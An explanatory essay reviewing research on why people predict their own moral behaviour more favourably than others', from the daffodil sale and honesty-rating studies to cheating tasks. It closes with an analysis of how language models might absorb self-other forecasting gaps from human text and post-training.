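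Neither view explains the forecasting error. In Moore and Small's account, people judge themselves more accurately than others because they know more about themselves. But in the daffodil study, students predicted their peers' behavior much more accurately than their own. Better self-knowledge can't explain this unless some of that knowledge is misleading, as knowledge of one's intentions may be.

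### How much of the difference can people defend?

Limited knowledge may justify only part of the difference between self-ratings and ratings of others. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) tried to measure that part. They relied on *social projection*, which means using oneself as evidence about other people. Dawes relied on it too when he treated one person's "yes" as a reason to expect the same answer from another.

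In their online study, participants rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much so"). They also rated how desirable each trait was. Ten traits concerned morality (such as honest and deceptive), ten concerned agency (such as competent and lazy), and ten concerned sociability (such as warm and rude). The main analysis included 270 people.

A person who rates herself and wants to estimate the average person can use the formula

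*P* = *cS* + *a*

*S* is her rating of herself and *P* is the rational estimate of the average person. The coefficient *c* measures how similar her self-ratings are to everyone else's. To find *c* and *a*, Tappin and McKay took the group's average self-rating on each of the ten traits in a domain and fitted the straight line that best predicted those averages from her self-ratings. If her ratings closely track the group's, *c* is high, and she should expect the average person to be much like her.

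For morality, *c* averaged 0.85 and *a* was 0.61. Participants rated themselves 5.93 on "honest", so they should have rated the average person 0.85 × 5.93 + 0.61, or 5.65. They actually rated the average person 4.44. The difference between the two ratings was therefore 1.49, when only 0.28 was justified.

This calculation treats the rating of others as the mistake. Tappin and McKay wanted to express the error as inflation of the self, so they reversed the question and asked what self-rating would have justified the rating that people gave to others. Solving the formula for *S*, with *O* for the observed rating of the average person and *I* for the inferred self-rating, gives

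*I* = (*O* − *a*) / *c* = (4.44 − 0.61) / 0.85 = 4.51

By this standard, people who rated the average person's honesty at 4.44 should have rated their own at 4.51. They rated it at 5.93, so the standard does not justify 1.42 points of the 1.49-point difference.

The equation printed in the paper instead divides *O* by *c* and then *adds* *a*, which gives 5.83 for honesty. With that figure, the indefensible part would shrink to 0.10, and people's belief in their superior honesty would look almost entirely reasonable. The printed equation can't be right, because it doesn't undo the original formula, *P* = *cS* + *a*. Putting 5.83 back into that formula gives 5.57, not 4.44. Tappin and McKay also seem to have used the printed equation in their calculations, since their reported intercepts match it. For a sociability trait of neutral desirability, those intercepts imply an inferred self-rating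 of about 9.4 on a scale that ends at 7.

The mistake does not affect Tappin and McKay's conclusions. It raises every inferred rating in a domain by the same amount, 1.33 points for morality. They compared the *slopes* of the ratings, meaning how much a rating rises with each extra point of desirability, rather than the ratings themselves, and adding a constant to every rating leaves the slope unchanged. A steep slope for self-ratings means that people claim good traits and deny bad ones.

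| Domain | Slope, self | Slope, inferred self | Slope, average person | Defensible part | Indefensible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Agency | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Sociability | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.01 |

The defensible part is the inferred slope minus the slope for the average person, and the indefensible part is the actual self slope minus the inferred one, apart from rounding. Limited knowledge can explain the whole difference for sociability. People vary a lot in how sociable they say they are, so a sociable person has little reason to assume others are like her. But almost everyone claims to be moral, so each person's claim is good evidence of what others would claim. Yet people projected their moral traits onto others with an average slope of only 0.25, when 0.85 would have been right. By this measure, 90%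 of participants inflated their morality, compared with 81% for agency and 50% for sociability.

The standard of accuracy here is how other people rate themselves, not how they behave. If everyone exaggerates their honesty, then 4.44 may be a fair rating of the average person, and the error lies entirely in the 5.93 that people gave themselves. The daffodil class shows the danger of this standard. If the students had assumed that their classmates would buy flowers at the rate they forecast for themselves, they would have expected 83% of them to buy one. This would have closed the gap between their forecasts for themselves and for others, but both forecasts would have been 40 points too high.

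Tappin and McKay's method shows that people's moral ratings of themselves are inconsistent with their ratings of others, and the studies of behavior suggest that the self-ratings are the larger source of error. The inconsistency doesn't have to come from a wish to feel superior. Tappin and McKay point out that trusting a dishonest person may do more harm than distrusting an honest one, so people could have good reason to be cautious about strangers' morals.

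### Does moral inflation make people feel good?

In 1988 Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that flattering illusions about oneself support mental health. If people inflate their virtues to feel good about themselves, we might expect those who inflate them most to have the highest self-esteem. Zell and colleagues found a moderate correlation (.34) between self-esteem and the better-than-average effect in general.

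Tappin and McKay found that self-esteem correlated with the indefensible part of people's self-enhancement on agency (.30) and sociability (.25). For morality, where the indefensible part was largest, the correlation was −.02. With about 270 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −.14 to .10, so a correlation as large as either of the other two is unlikely.

This is a problem for the idea that people exaggerate their moral superiority because it makes them feel better, but less of a problem for the idea that they do it because they want to feel better. People with low self-esteem may have the strongest reason to think themselves moral, just as participants in the 1995 experiments had reason to favor their own qualities after failing a test. If insecure people exaggerate their morality because they need to, and secure people because they already think highly of themselves, the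 two tendencies could cancel out. As with trust in introspection, a motive that everyone shared equally would raise all the ratings without producing any correlation with self-esteem.

Self-esteem correlated at .34 with how favorably people described their own morals, but not with the part of their belief in their moral superiority that they couldn't justify. People who feel good about themselves therefore tend to think they are good, but they don't seem to need to see other people as worse.

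### Less evil or more virtuous

When people call themselves more moral than others, they may mean that they do more good or that they do less harm. Klein and Epley, in *Maybe holier, but definitely less evil, than you* (2016), pointed out that earlier research had overlooked this ambiguity. They found that people believe they are less evil than others more reliably than they believe they are more virtuous.

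Klein and Epley followed this up the next year with four more experiments. Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* describes one in which pairs of participants had a chance to win $10, and the researchers told one member of each pair to keep either $9 or only $1 of it. Everyone then judged whether that person would have made the same choice freely. Those who had kept $9 were less likely than their partners to think the selfish split reflected their true character, but those who had kept $1 were no more likely than their partners to think the generous split did.

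The other experiments had similar results. People predicted that they would feel worse than others after giving away just $1 of $6, but no better than others after giving away $5. They thought they would give more in their most selfish moment than others would in theirs, but did not think this of their most generous moment. They considered themselves less likely than others to steal a $20 tip left for a waiter, but about equally likely to return a lost wallet. Klein and Epley summarize the results slightly more cautiously, describing the differences for good acts as weaker, not absent.

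People claimed to be less selfish but not more generous, although a wish to think as well of themselves as possible should have led them to claim both. The results fit better with a wish to avoid seeing oneself as a bad person, which is closer to protecting a self-image than to improving it.

This pattern could also arise without any wish to think well of oneself. Chicago Booth's press release *"Holier than thou" or less evil than you?* points to the asymmetry familiar from Pronin's work, that people judge themselves by their motives and others by their behavior. Suppose most people mean well. When someone does a good deed, her intention matches her act, so she and an observer judge it the same way. When she does something selfish, their judgments differ, because she knows she meant well but the observer sees only the selfish act. In the fourth experiment, people who tended to attribute cynical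 motives to themselves showed a smaller asymmetry, as this explanation predicts.

Trait ratings don't show the same pattern. Zell and colleagues found a larger better-than-average effect for positive qualities than for negative ones, though they included nonmoral qualities such as abilities. In Tappin and McKay's data, the average difference between self and others was 1.48 points for the five good moral traits and 1.43 for the five bad ones, so people favored themselves about equally on both. The asymmetry may apply more to particular acts than to general descriptions of character.

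Buying a daffodil is a specific good act, yet students thought they were much more likely to do it than their classmates were. Perhaps they cared less about seeing themselves as generous than about not seeing themselves as someone who refuses to help a cancer charity. Researchers could test this by asking some students how likely they and their classmates are to buy a flower, and asking others how likely they and their classmates are to walk past the stall without buying one. Both questions are about the same choice, so the two groups' average answers about themselves should add up to 100%, as should their average answers about classmates. If the explanation is right, the gap between students' predictions for themselves and for their classmates should be larger when the question is about walking past.

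## Cases where the gap shrinks or reverses, and what they rule out

All four explanations fit the daffodil result, but their predictions differ more for other kinds of forecast. The table shows what each predicts when an act has no moral meaning, when the question is about a private trait such as anxiety, when people come from a culture that stresses social constraints, and when they forecast one stranger's behavior instead of a crowd's.

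| Explanation | Morally neutral acts | Private traits | Cultures that stress social constraint | One stranger, compared with a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of base rates | Errors in either direction | Errors, unless private evidence is strong | No clear prediction | Same forecast |
| Trust in introspection | Errors that follow intentions | People know themselves best | Smaller gap, if people trust their intentions less | Same forecast |
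| Neglect of situations | Errors wherever circumstances matter | Little error | Smaller gap | Same forecast |
| Self-enhancement | Little error | Flattering errors | A gap for whatever the culture values | Same forecast |

The last column is the same in every row because each explanation is about how people predict their own behavior, and the stranger and the crowd are both other people.

### Cheating less than expected

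Teper (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, found that students cheated less on a test than others expected to, the opposite of what we would expect if people flattered themselves. She and two colleagues at the University of Toronto gave students 15 tedious arithmetic problems and offered $5 for getting at least ten right. Because of a supposed software glitch, pressing the space bar revealed the answer, and the students thought nobody could tell whether they had pressed it. Another group saw the same problems one by one and said whether they would reveal each answer. This group expected to cheat on an average of 4.82 problems, but the students who took the test cheated on an average of 0.96.

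Only 39 people took part in this comparison. The forecasts also varied far more than the behavior (standard deviations of 5.32 and 1.65), so a few people who expected to cheat on almost every problem may have raised the average forecast. But a larger pilot study, in which forecasters gave a single total, found a difference of about the same size.

Teper and her colleagues think that real temptation stirs up feelings that hold people back, and that forecasters don't feel them strongly enough. Sensors on the students' bodies recorded more arousal in those who could really cheat than in the forecasters, on all three measures. The link between arousal and honesty is less certain, because neither of the two measures in the final model significantly predicted cheating once the analysis accounted for which group people were in. In a follow-up, *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors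 and Moral Forecasts*, Teper, Tullett and colleagues asked whether people fail to anticipate how they will feel, and again found that forecasters predicted too much cheating.

Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad repeated the original study with far more people. Theirs was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected their data. *Published in JESP* (Urban, 2024), a notice from the Norwegian School of Economics, gives their results. In the table, *d* is a difference measured in standard deviations, and φ is a correlation between two yes/no variables.

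| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,839 people in Canada | Forecast and actual cheating on the arithmetic task | Forecasts much too high (*d* = 0.69) |
| 1 | The same sample | Forecast and actual cheating in a "mind game" | No reliable difference (φ = 0.03) |
| 2 | 1,381 people in the United States | Forecast and actual cheating on the arithmetic task | Forecasts much too high (*d* = 0.72) |
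| 2 | The same sample | An attempt to correct the forecasts | No effect (*d* = 0.01) |

The error on the arithmetic task is therefore real, and it doesn't depend on a laboratory or on wearing electrodes. But it did not appear in the mind game, where people choose something in their heads and then report whether it matched an outcome, so nobody can detect a lie. Perhaps people taking the arithmetic test suspected that the computer was recording their space bar presses, while forecasters accepted the promise that it wasn't. That would explain why the two tasks differ, though the experiments didn't test it.

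These results count against the idea that people always forecast too favorably in order to think well of themselves. They don't rule out a wish to seem better than *other people*, because participants in both experiments predicted, as people usually do, that others would cheat much more than they would themselves. But because people cheated on the arithmetic task even less than they had forecast for themselves, their predictions about others were less accurate than their predictions about themselves.

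Neglect of situations fits better. If the feelings or suspicions that arise during the test keep people honest, then forecasters overlooked an effect of the situation, as the students in the savings study did when they expected no benefit from reporting their progress. Trust in introspection also fits if the thought that came to forecasters' minds was the appeal of an easy $5. Base-rate neglect does not explain the error, because someone who started from the rate of cheating she expected in others would have predicted even more cheating for herself and been more wrong.

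### Children who keep their promises

Dunning and his colleagues reasoned that people overestimate their good deeds because they see themselves as free agents. If so, the error should be smaller in collectivist cultures, which emphasize social roles and obligations, than in individualist ones, which emphasize personal choice. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) tested this with situations such as dividing a reward, donating money and avoiding rude behavior. People from individualist cultures overestimated how generously they would act, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate. Both groups were roughly right about their peers.

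Dunning describes one of the tests, with young children at a summer school on Mallorca. The children predicted how many candies they would donate to other children if asked, and how many other children would donate on average. A week later, the researchers asked them to donate. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer candies than they had predicted, but those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had predicted.

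Children from different countries differ in more than individualism. The fourth study helps here, because Balcetis and colleagues found the same difference between collectivists and individualists from a single cultural group. A second problem is that a forecast can be accurate either because it is modest or because the person gives a lot. If the Spanish children promised as many candies as the British children but gave more away, they were better at keeping promises, not more realistic about themselves. Each group's average promise and average gift would show which explanation is right.

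The finding fits both explanations in which people put too much faith in their own will, whether by trusting their intentions or by overlooking circumstances. To separate the two, researchers could run the jigsaw experiment with collectivists and see whether they expect to help less in a group. If their forecasts are realistic on average but the same in both situations, they must be discounting their intentions without noticing the effect of the group.

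Self-enhancement explains the result less easily. In Zell's meta-analysis, East Asians rated themselves above average on loyalty and similar traits at least as much as Westerners did. If people flatter themselves on whatever their culture values, collectivists should also overestimate their generosity. The comparison is loose because the populations differ (East Asian and Spanish), and so do the tasks (rating one's loyalty and promising candy). Balcetis and colleagues interpret their findings in terms of motives that differ between cultures, so they don't rule out motivation.

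Base-rate neglect remains possible but explains little here. Both groups had a good idea of what their peers would do, so the groups differed in whether they expected the same of themselves.

### One student and the whole student body

In Critcher and Dunning's pilot study, people judged the unknown student LB to be more honest than students in general, although nobody gains self-esteem from flattering LB. Critcher and Dunning then ran six studies of when forecasts for a random individual exceed forecasts for their population. The table gives average forecasts from three of these studies. As in the pilot, separate groups judged the population and the individual.

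| Kind of act | Example | Students in general | One random student | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfless | Giving up a bus seat to an elderly person | 28.3% | 36.1% | 7.8 |
| Selfish | Copying a neighbor's exam answers | 23.1% | 25.6% | 2.5 |
| Selfless, strong moral meaning | Donating to Doctors Without Borders | 40.0% | 49.7% | 9.7 |
| Selfless, weak moral meaning | Donating to the US Chamber of Commerce | 32.7% | 35.6% | 2.9 |
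| Nonmoral, needs personal initiative | Starting a student club | 30.2% | 36.6% | 6.4 |
| Nonmoral, follows social pressure | Buying the most advertised smartphone | 50.9% | 51.7% | 0.8 |

Critcher and Dunning conclude that people consider conscience or will when predicting an individual's behavior, but norms and social pressure when predicting a population's. Selfless acts and personal projects seem to come from within, so people expect more of them from an individual than from a population. In another experiment, students predicted how many players would give a partner only one cent out of $10. Making the players anonymous, which removes the social pressure to share, led students to expect more selfishness from players in general but not from a single player.

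The researchers also checked whether people see an individual as more like themselves than a population is. Participants used their own likely behavior as a guide equally in both cases. An inflated view of oneself therefore doesn't seem to raise predictions for an individual more than for a population.

None of the four explanations, in its simple form, predicted this. The result fits trust in introspection best, because people give weight to an inner force. But they could not have observed the stranger's conscience, so people can expect good intentions to prevail without having access to them. The result also weakens self-enhancement as a complete explanation, since people extend to strangers part of what looks like favoritism toward themselves.

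That part may be smaller than the pilot's 14 points suggested, because the selfless acts in the table show differences of only about 8 to 10 points, roughly a third of the gap in the daffodil study. The difference between individuals and crowds also can't explain why people think themselves less evil than others more reliably than they think themselves more virtuous, because forecasts for individuals and crowds differ mostly on *good* acts.

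Critcher and Dunning measured forecasts but did not measure what students did, so these studies can't show whether people are too optimistic about individuals or too pessimistic about groups.

### What friends and family know

A stranger's only advantage is detachment, but a roommate or parent also knows the person. Dunning reports that in a 1999 study by Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross, roommates and parents predicted more accurately than students how long the students' romances would last. He also cites research in which peers' ratings were better than naval officers' impressions of themselves at predicting which officers would be promoted early. In his view, peers who know a person well predict better than that person does when the outcome matters to the person.

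Dunning presents these as findings about discrimination, which limits what can explain them. Students who overlook how often college romances end will be too optimistic, but that alone won't make them worse at telling which romances will last. Nor will a wish for a happy ending, if it raises everyone's estimated odds by the same factor.

Something must instead disturb the order in which the forecasts rank the couples. The students might give so much weight to how they feel at the moment that they neglect evidence their roommates notice, such as frequent quarrels. This would fit the explanation based on trust in introspection. A motive could also disturb the order if some students deceive themselves much more than others. The result has nothing to do with moral superiority, because staying together isn't a good deed.

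In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*, the psychologist Simine Vazire explains her more general *self-other knowledge asymmetry model*. According to the model, people are better than others at judging their own internal traits, such as anxiety, while others who know them well are better at judging their overt behavior, such as how much they talk. Others are also better at judging *evaluative* traits, meaning very desirable or undesirable ones such as intelligence.

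Vazire tested the model by comparing people's self-ratings and their friends' ratings of them with how they behaved in the laboratory. To measure anxiety, for example, she had people give a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and had coders watch the videos for nervous movements.

| Kind of trait | Examples | Who was more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Anxiety, self-esteem | Self |
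| External and fairly neutral | Assertiveness, talkativeness | No difference |
| Evaluative | Intelligence, creativity | Friends |

Under the model, friends should have done better on external traits, so the tie there is a partial failure of the model. An earlier study by Vazire and Matthias Mehl also found a tie overall. Participants wore a device that recorded snatches of sound over four days, and the researchers compared the recordings with how participants and people close to them thought the participants typically behaved. Participants were more accurate about how much they argued, and people close to them were more accurate about how often the participants attended class.

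So peers don't have a general advantage in predicting everyday, morally neutral behavior. They do have an advantage in judging intelligence and creativity, as we would expect if a wish to think well of oneself distorts judgment, though people may also struggle to judge their own intelligence because they rarely see how others think. The results for internal traits support the introspection account's claim that the problem lies in *how* people use introspection, since it is good evidence about whether someone feels anxious but much weaker evidence about whether she will buy a flower.

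Self-enhancement doesn't fit all of Vazire's findings. In her research, friends and family rated people more favorably than people rated themselves, but were still better at telling who was more intelligent or creative. Level error seems to depend on how close the relationship is. A mother's forecast about her daughter may be less realistic than forecasts about a crowd of classmates.

Dunning points to a case in which people know themselves well and misjudge everybody else. They can feel their own doubts but can't see other people's, so they tend to hold the unflattering view that they are unusually shy, self-critical and indecisive. For example, college students have private reservations about heavy drinking, assume that others don't share them, and go along with the crowd.

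### Too little faith in others

People misjudge others' self-interest as well as their honesty and drinking. In 1998, Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported that people overestimate how much self-interest drives others' attitudes and intentions. Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated two of their studies with 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain. Participants overestimated how much payment would affect others' willingness to give blood, by 0.59 standard deviations in the United States and 0.57 in Britain. They also overestimated how strongly people's views on smoking policy depend on whether they smoke, by 0.75 and 0.84 standard deviations, respectively.

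The smoking result is good evidence of an error about others, because what people say they think of a policy is a reasonable measure of their opinion. The blood donation result is less conclusive, because Lyu and colleagues compared the estimates with what people said they would do and didn't observe anyone giving blood. The students in the jigsaw study denied that their situation would affect them, but it did. Payment is also part of a situation, and if people similarly underestimate how much it would sway them, the estimates for others could be closer to the truth than what people said about themselves.

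Other studies avoid this problem by observing behavior. Critcher and Dunning cite work in which people underestimated how many players would be trustworthy in a game played for money, and how likely others were to help when asked. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* reports that managers expected 55% of people to lie in a die-rolling game, 25 percentage points above the true rate. People in the general population also overestimated the rate.

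One reason for such cynicism could be one-sided feedback. People discover their mistake when they trust someone dishonest, but not when they refuse to trust someone honest. Tappin and McKay describe this idea, which comes from Detlef Fetchenhauer and Dunning, in *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*.

Suppose 80% of strangers are honest, and 100 people each trust one of them. Twenty are betrayed, conclude only a third of strangers are honest, and never trust one again. The other 80 keep trusting strangers and eventually learn the true rate. The group's average estimate is about 71%, which is too low, even though nobody wanted to think badly of others.

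This explains errors about others without any of the four mechanisms. It could also make people feel morally superior even if their view of themselves is accurate. Tappin and McKay had more than 1,600 people play games for small sums to test whether feeling morally superior goes with better or worse behavior. Those who felt most superior were no more or less trusting, trustworthy or fair than the rest.

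Simão and Mata (2023), in *Self-other differences in social mindfulness*, propose that people's cynicism comes from their own temptations. They asked students to imagine choosing one of three objects, such as two green apples and a red one, before a stranger chose. They counted taking the red apple as selfish because it leaves the stranger no choice of color. The 77 students in the first study made the selfish choice 59.4% of the time and predicted that somebody else would make it 63.6% of the time, a barely statistically significant difference.

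In the second study, 121 students also reported how tempted and torn they had felt, and estimated how many other people would make the same choice. They felt more conflict when they chose considerately than when they chose selfishly (an average of 3.20 versus 2.50 on a nine-point scale). The more conflict they felt, the fewer people they expected to choose as they did. Simão and Mata conclude that a considerate person who had to resist a selfish impulse assumes that others will give in to it.

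The effect is small. Each extra point of conflict lowered the estimate by about 3 percentage points, so the average difference in conflict accounts for only about 2 percentage points. The effect may also be reasonable, because someone who almost chose the other apple has learned that the decision is close and should expect other people to be divided. The choices were also imaginary, so the students may have been more considerate than they would be with real fruit.

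Still, the study offers an explanation other than self-enhancement. Simão and Mata point out that students who wanted to protect a moral self-image would have been unlikely to admit to selfish temptations. If the researchers are right, people also use introspection to predict others, but assume that others feel selfish impulses without restraining them.

Young children can make the reverse error. *I should but I won't* studied children aged 3 to 8. They all said people should share equally and predicted that other children had shared equally with them, but only the 7- and 8-year-olds shared equally themselves. When the researchers asked another group to predict their own sharing, the younger children correctly said they would favor themselves. These children knew what was right and wanted more for themselves, but evidently that was not enough to make them overestimate their own generosity.

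### When the lower forecast is better

In most of the moral forecasts above, adults expect better behavior from themselves than from others. Which forecast is more accurate then depends largely on how people really behave. If *s* is the self-prediction, *p* is the lower peer prediction and *r* is the actual rate of the good deed, the peer prediction is closer to the truth whenever

*r* < (*s* + *p*) / 2

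For the daffodil sale, the halfway point between self-predictions and peer predictions is 69.5%, well above the 43% who bought a flower. It is 74% for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 78.5% for the voting study, and the actual rate in both was 61%. Peer predictions were more accurate in all three studies because many people didn't do the good deed. If 80% had done it and the predictions had been the same, self-predictions would have been more accurate in all three.

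In the arithmetic test, for example, students left the answer hidden on about 94% of the problems, while forecasters predicted that they themselves would do so on 68%. Any lower forecast for other people therefore had to be less accurate.

People therefore predict others better than themselves when the behavior is a good deed that takes some effort and that many people don't get around to. The pattern doesn't hold for ordinary honesty in the arithmetic test or for private feelings. For neutral habits such as talking a lot, neither kind of prediction is clearly more accurate.

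Dunning advises people who want to predict their own behavior to ask what others are likely to do. This is good advice for charity sales, where people predict others more accurately than themselves. But a student wondering whether she would cheat on the arithmetic test would have done better to trust her prediction about herself than her opinion of her classmates. It would have been better still to find out how often people had cheated on the test before.

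## What a language model could learn from human text about self and others

A language model could forecast its own behavior too favorably without having any intentions or any wish to look good. People often write that they would help a stranger, so a model that has learned to predict their words may write it too. It would then be copying the result of a human mechanism without using the mechanism itself. The copied answer would stay favorable whatever the model was disposed to do, whereas a student who trusts her intentions too much bases her forecast on a real intention and changes the forecast when the intention changes.

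A language model that learns to copy people's predictions about themselves can come close to running the mechanism that produces them. People who write that they care about a charity often go on to say they will give to it, and a model has to learn this pattern to predict their next words. It then has something like the rule by which people overweight their intentions when predicting their own behavior, and it can apply that rule to any intention in its prompt. But human text can't give the model information about what it will do itself.

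### What text contains

Each of the four explanations combines an input with a rule for using it, and self-enhancement adds a motive.

| Explanation | Input | Rule | Motive | What a model could learn from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of base rates | How often people act | Use the rate for others more than for oneself | None | The rates, and the habit of leaving them out |
| Trust in introspection | One's own intentions and feelings | Give them more weight than they deserve | None | The rule, but not the private signal |
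| Neglect of situations | A description of the circumstances | Allow for them in others, not in oneself | None | The input and the rule |
| Self-enhancement | Which acts are good, and who "I" is | Prefer the favorable answer | Wish to think well of oneself | The favorable answers, but not the wish behind them |

Text about base rates and the effects of situations mostly describes other people, as in turnout figures and textbook accounts of the bystander effect. Flattering claims about what someone would do appear mostly in the first person. The division is rough, because people also write confessions about themselves and praise for heroes. But if it holds on average, a model could learn to write differently about "people" and "I". It could then seem to neglect base rates and situations when it writes about itself, even though it has learned the relevant facts.

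Models seem to learn a good deal about how circumstances affect people. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used models to predict the results of 276 field experiments from the economics literature and reported 78% accuracy. The models had more trouble with experiments on social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are the closest to the good deeds in this research. Since the experiments were in published papers, some of the correct answers may have come from memory.

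A model can also reproduce a human inconsistency between self and other. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then revised the estimate after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. Their answers came close to what Bayes' theorem requires. Yet the models condemned a hypothetical person who had reasoned the same way, even more than people do.

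People may condemn such reasoning because they want to appear egalitarian. The models could give the same verdict without wanting this, because one question resembles statistics texts, which teach the calculation, and the other resembles everyday moral writing, which condemns the conclusion.

### A pretrained model that answers as a person

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, not what they later do. Suppose its training text included many answers to questions about a charity sale, in the same proportions as in the daffodil class. When completing one student's answer about herself, a perfect predictor would write 83% of the time that she will buy a flower. When completing her estimate for her classmates, it would write about 56%. The model would reproduce the original study's 27-point self-other gap without overweighting an intention or trying to look generous.

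The gap also depends on who seems to be writing. If the peer question looked like part of a psychology paper, the best completion would be the measured 43%, and the gap would grow to 40 points. A pretrained model should therefore show at least the human gap when it answers both questions as an ordinary person would, and a larger gap when it bases its answer about others on research.

A language model's discrimination should be poor unless the prompt describes the person. Without a description, the model would give the same answer for students who will buy a flower and those who won't. If the prompt included each student's interest in the charity, the model could do better, much as the informed strangers did in the voting study.

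In human text, "I" usually refers to a person. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) examined 42,500 passages that Pythia-410M, a small pretrained model, wrote in response to prompts about inner life. Only 62 contained a first-person statement about being an AI, and all 62 were accidental. Models can also continue to write as a person after post-training. When Šekrst asked the post-trained version of another small model, OLMo 2 1B, for a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by a river or a jog through a park.

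These answers can't be right or wrong about the model until researchers specify which of its behaviors to compare them with. If the story continued to the day of the sale, the model would have the student buy a flower about as often as people do in similar stories. That rate may differ from how often real students buy flowers, and from how often the finished assistant helps when it has a chance to.

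### How post-training could change the gap

Post-training could change what a model claims about itself, how it behaves, or both. The hypothetical model below starts with the daffodil figures.

| Change in post-training | Self-prediction | Forecast for people | Model's own behavior | Self-other gap | Level error, self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 56% | 43% | +27 | +40 |
| More favorable claims | 95% | 56% | 43% | +39 | +52 |
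| More favorable claims and better behavior | 95% | 56% | 95% | +39 | 0 |
| Better behavior, claims held to the forecast for people | 56% | 56% | 95% | 0 | −39 |
| Better behavior, very modest claims | 40% | 56% | 95% | −16 | −55 |

The second and third rows have the same self-other gap, but the self-prediction is far too high in one and exactly right in the other. Unlike the students in the daffodil class, a model isn't part of the population it predicts, so it can forecast 95% for itself and 56% for people without contradiction.

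Models do behave differently from people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with people in economic games. Across human studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 20% to 50%. Every model either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated. A cooperative model could therefore be right to predict more cooperation from itself than from people.

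Researchers disagree about how much of the assistant's character post-training creates. *Story Imprinting* (2026) attributes the *persona selection model* to Marks and colleagues. In this view, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar hypothesis, in which post-training shapes the assistant from fragments of many speakers and the values those fragments contain. If either account is right, the assistant could inherit people's tendency to describe themselves favorably, even if no developer intended it.

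*Story Imprinting* shows that text about others can also change how an assistant behaves. Researchers trained models further on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistant picked up some of the characters' traits, including arbitrary ones such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. Reports of how people behave may therefore influence a model's own behavior as well as its predictions about others.

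### Self and other at each stage of training

Researchers can compare these possibilities using models whose developers release intermediate versions, such as OLMo 2 1B. After pretraining, its developers used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and then *preference optimization*, which makes it more likely to give the kind of answer raters prefer.

Šekrst measured the probability each version assigned to sentences such as "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today". There were ten matched sets, some with an animal or an object in place of "you". The table shows the average log-probability of the first-person sentences minus that of the others. The last column shows roughly how many times more often the first-person wording appeared in the text used at that stage.

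| Stage | Self minus other | First-person wording relative to other wording |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | +0.15 | 4.9 times |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −0.36 | 2.2 times |
| After preference optimization | −0.21 | 1.5 times |
| Finished model | −0.22 | Not measured |

If these are natural logarithms, the pretrained model assigned each piece of the self sentence a probability about 16% higher on average, and the fine-tuned model assigned it one about 30% lower. People write more about their own feelings than about their readers', which would explain the pretraining result. Fine-tuning reversed the difference, perhaps because example dialogues are more often about the user's feelings than the assistant's.

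But the frequencies don't explain the reversal well. First-person wording was still more common than the alternative in both post-training collections. Among the seven sets that Šekrst could compare individually, a larger fall in the frequency of first-person wording did not go with a larger fall in its probability. The correlation was −.38, with a 95% confidence interval from about −.88 to .52, so the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive. Šekrst drew no conclusion about the cause.

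Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, found a difference in the opposite direction before post-training. They asked 206 models to answer a questionnaire both as themselves and as a typical person, and 183 gave enough valid answers to score. On a scale from 0 to 1, pretrained models endorsed statements about distress, flaws and risky ambitions 0.09 more for the typical person than for themselves.

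The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Šekrst compared the probability of sentences, while Plisiecki and colleagues compared agreement with mostly unflattering statements. People write a lot about their own anxiety, but they also tend to deny bad traits in themselves more than in the average person. A model that learned both habits could produce both results.

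Post-training strengthened the correlation between how little a model admitted about itself and how much more it attributed to a simulated person, from .45 to .86. Part of this correlation is automatic because a model's answers about itself enter both measures, so the raw scores are clearer. In an earlier round with 41 finished assistants, the quarter that admitted least about themselves scored 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when simulating a person. The quarter that admitted most scored 0.54 and 0.58.

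Models also described themselves as warmer and more easily delighted after post-training. These scores rose in 62 of the 67 models that Plisiecki and colleagues tested before and after post-training, by an average of 0.20. Admissions of distress and flaws did not fall on average, but larger post-trained models admitted less than smaller ones. Models had to answer in a restricted format before post-training and answered in a chat afterward, so the format could explain some of the change.

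A person who claimed more warmth and fewer flaws than others would look like a clear case of self-enhancement. Plisiecki and colleagues compare the model's suppressed admissions to people's habit of giving socially desirable answers, except that the people who prepared the training data manage the impression. The developers want an appealing and safe assistant, and the model can give favorable answers without sharing that motive.

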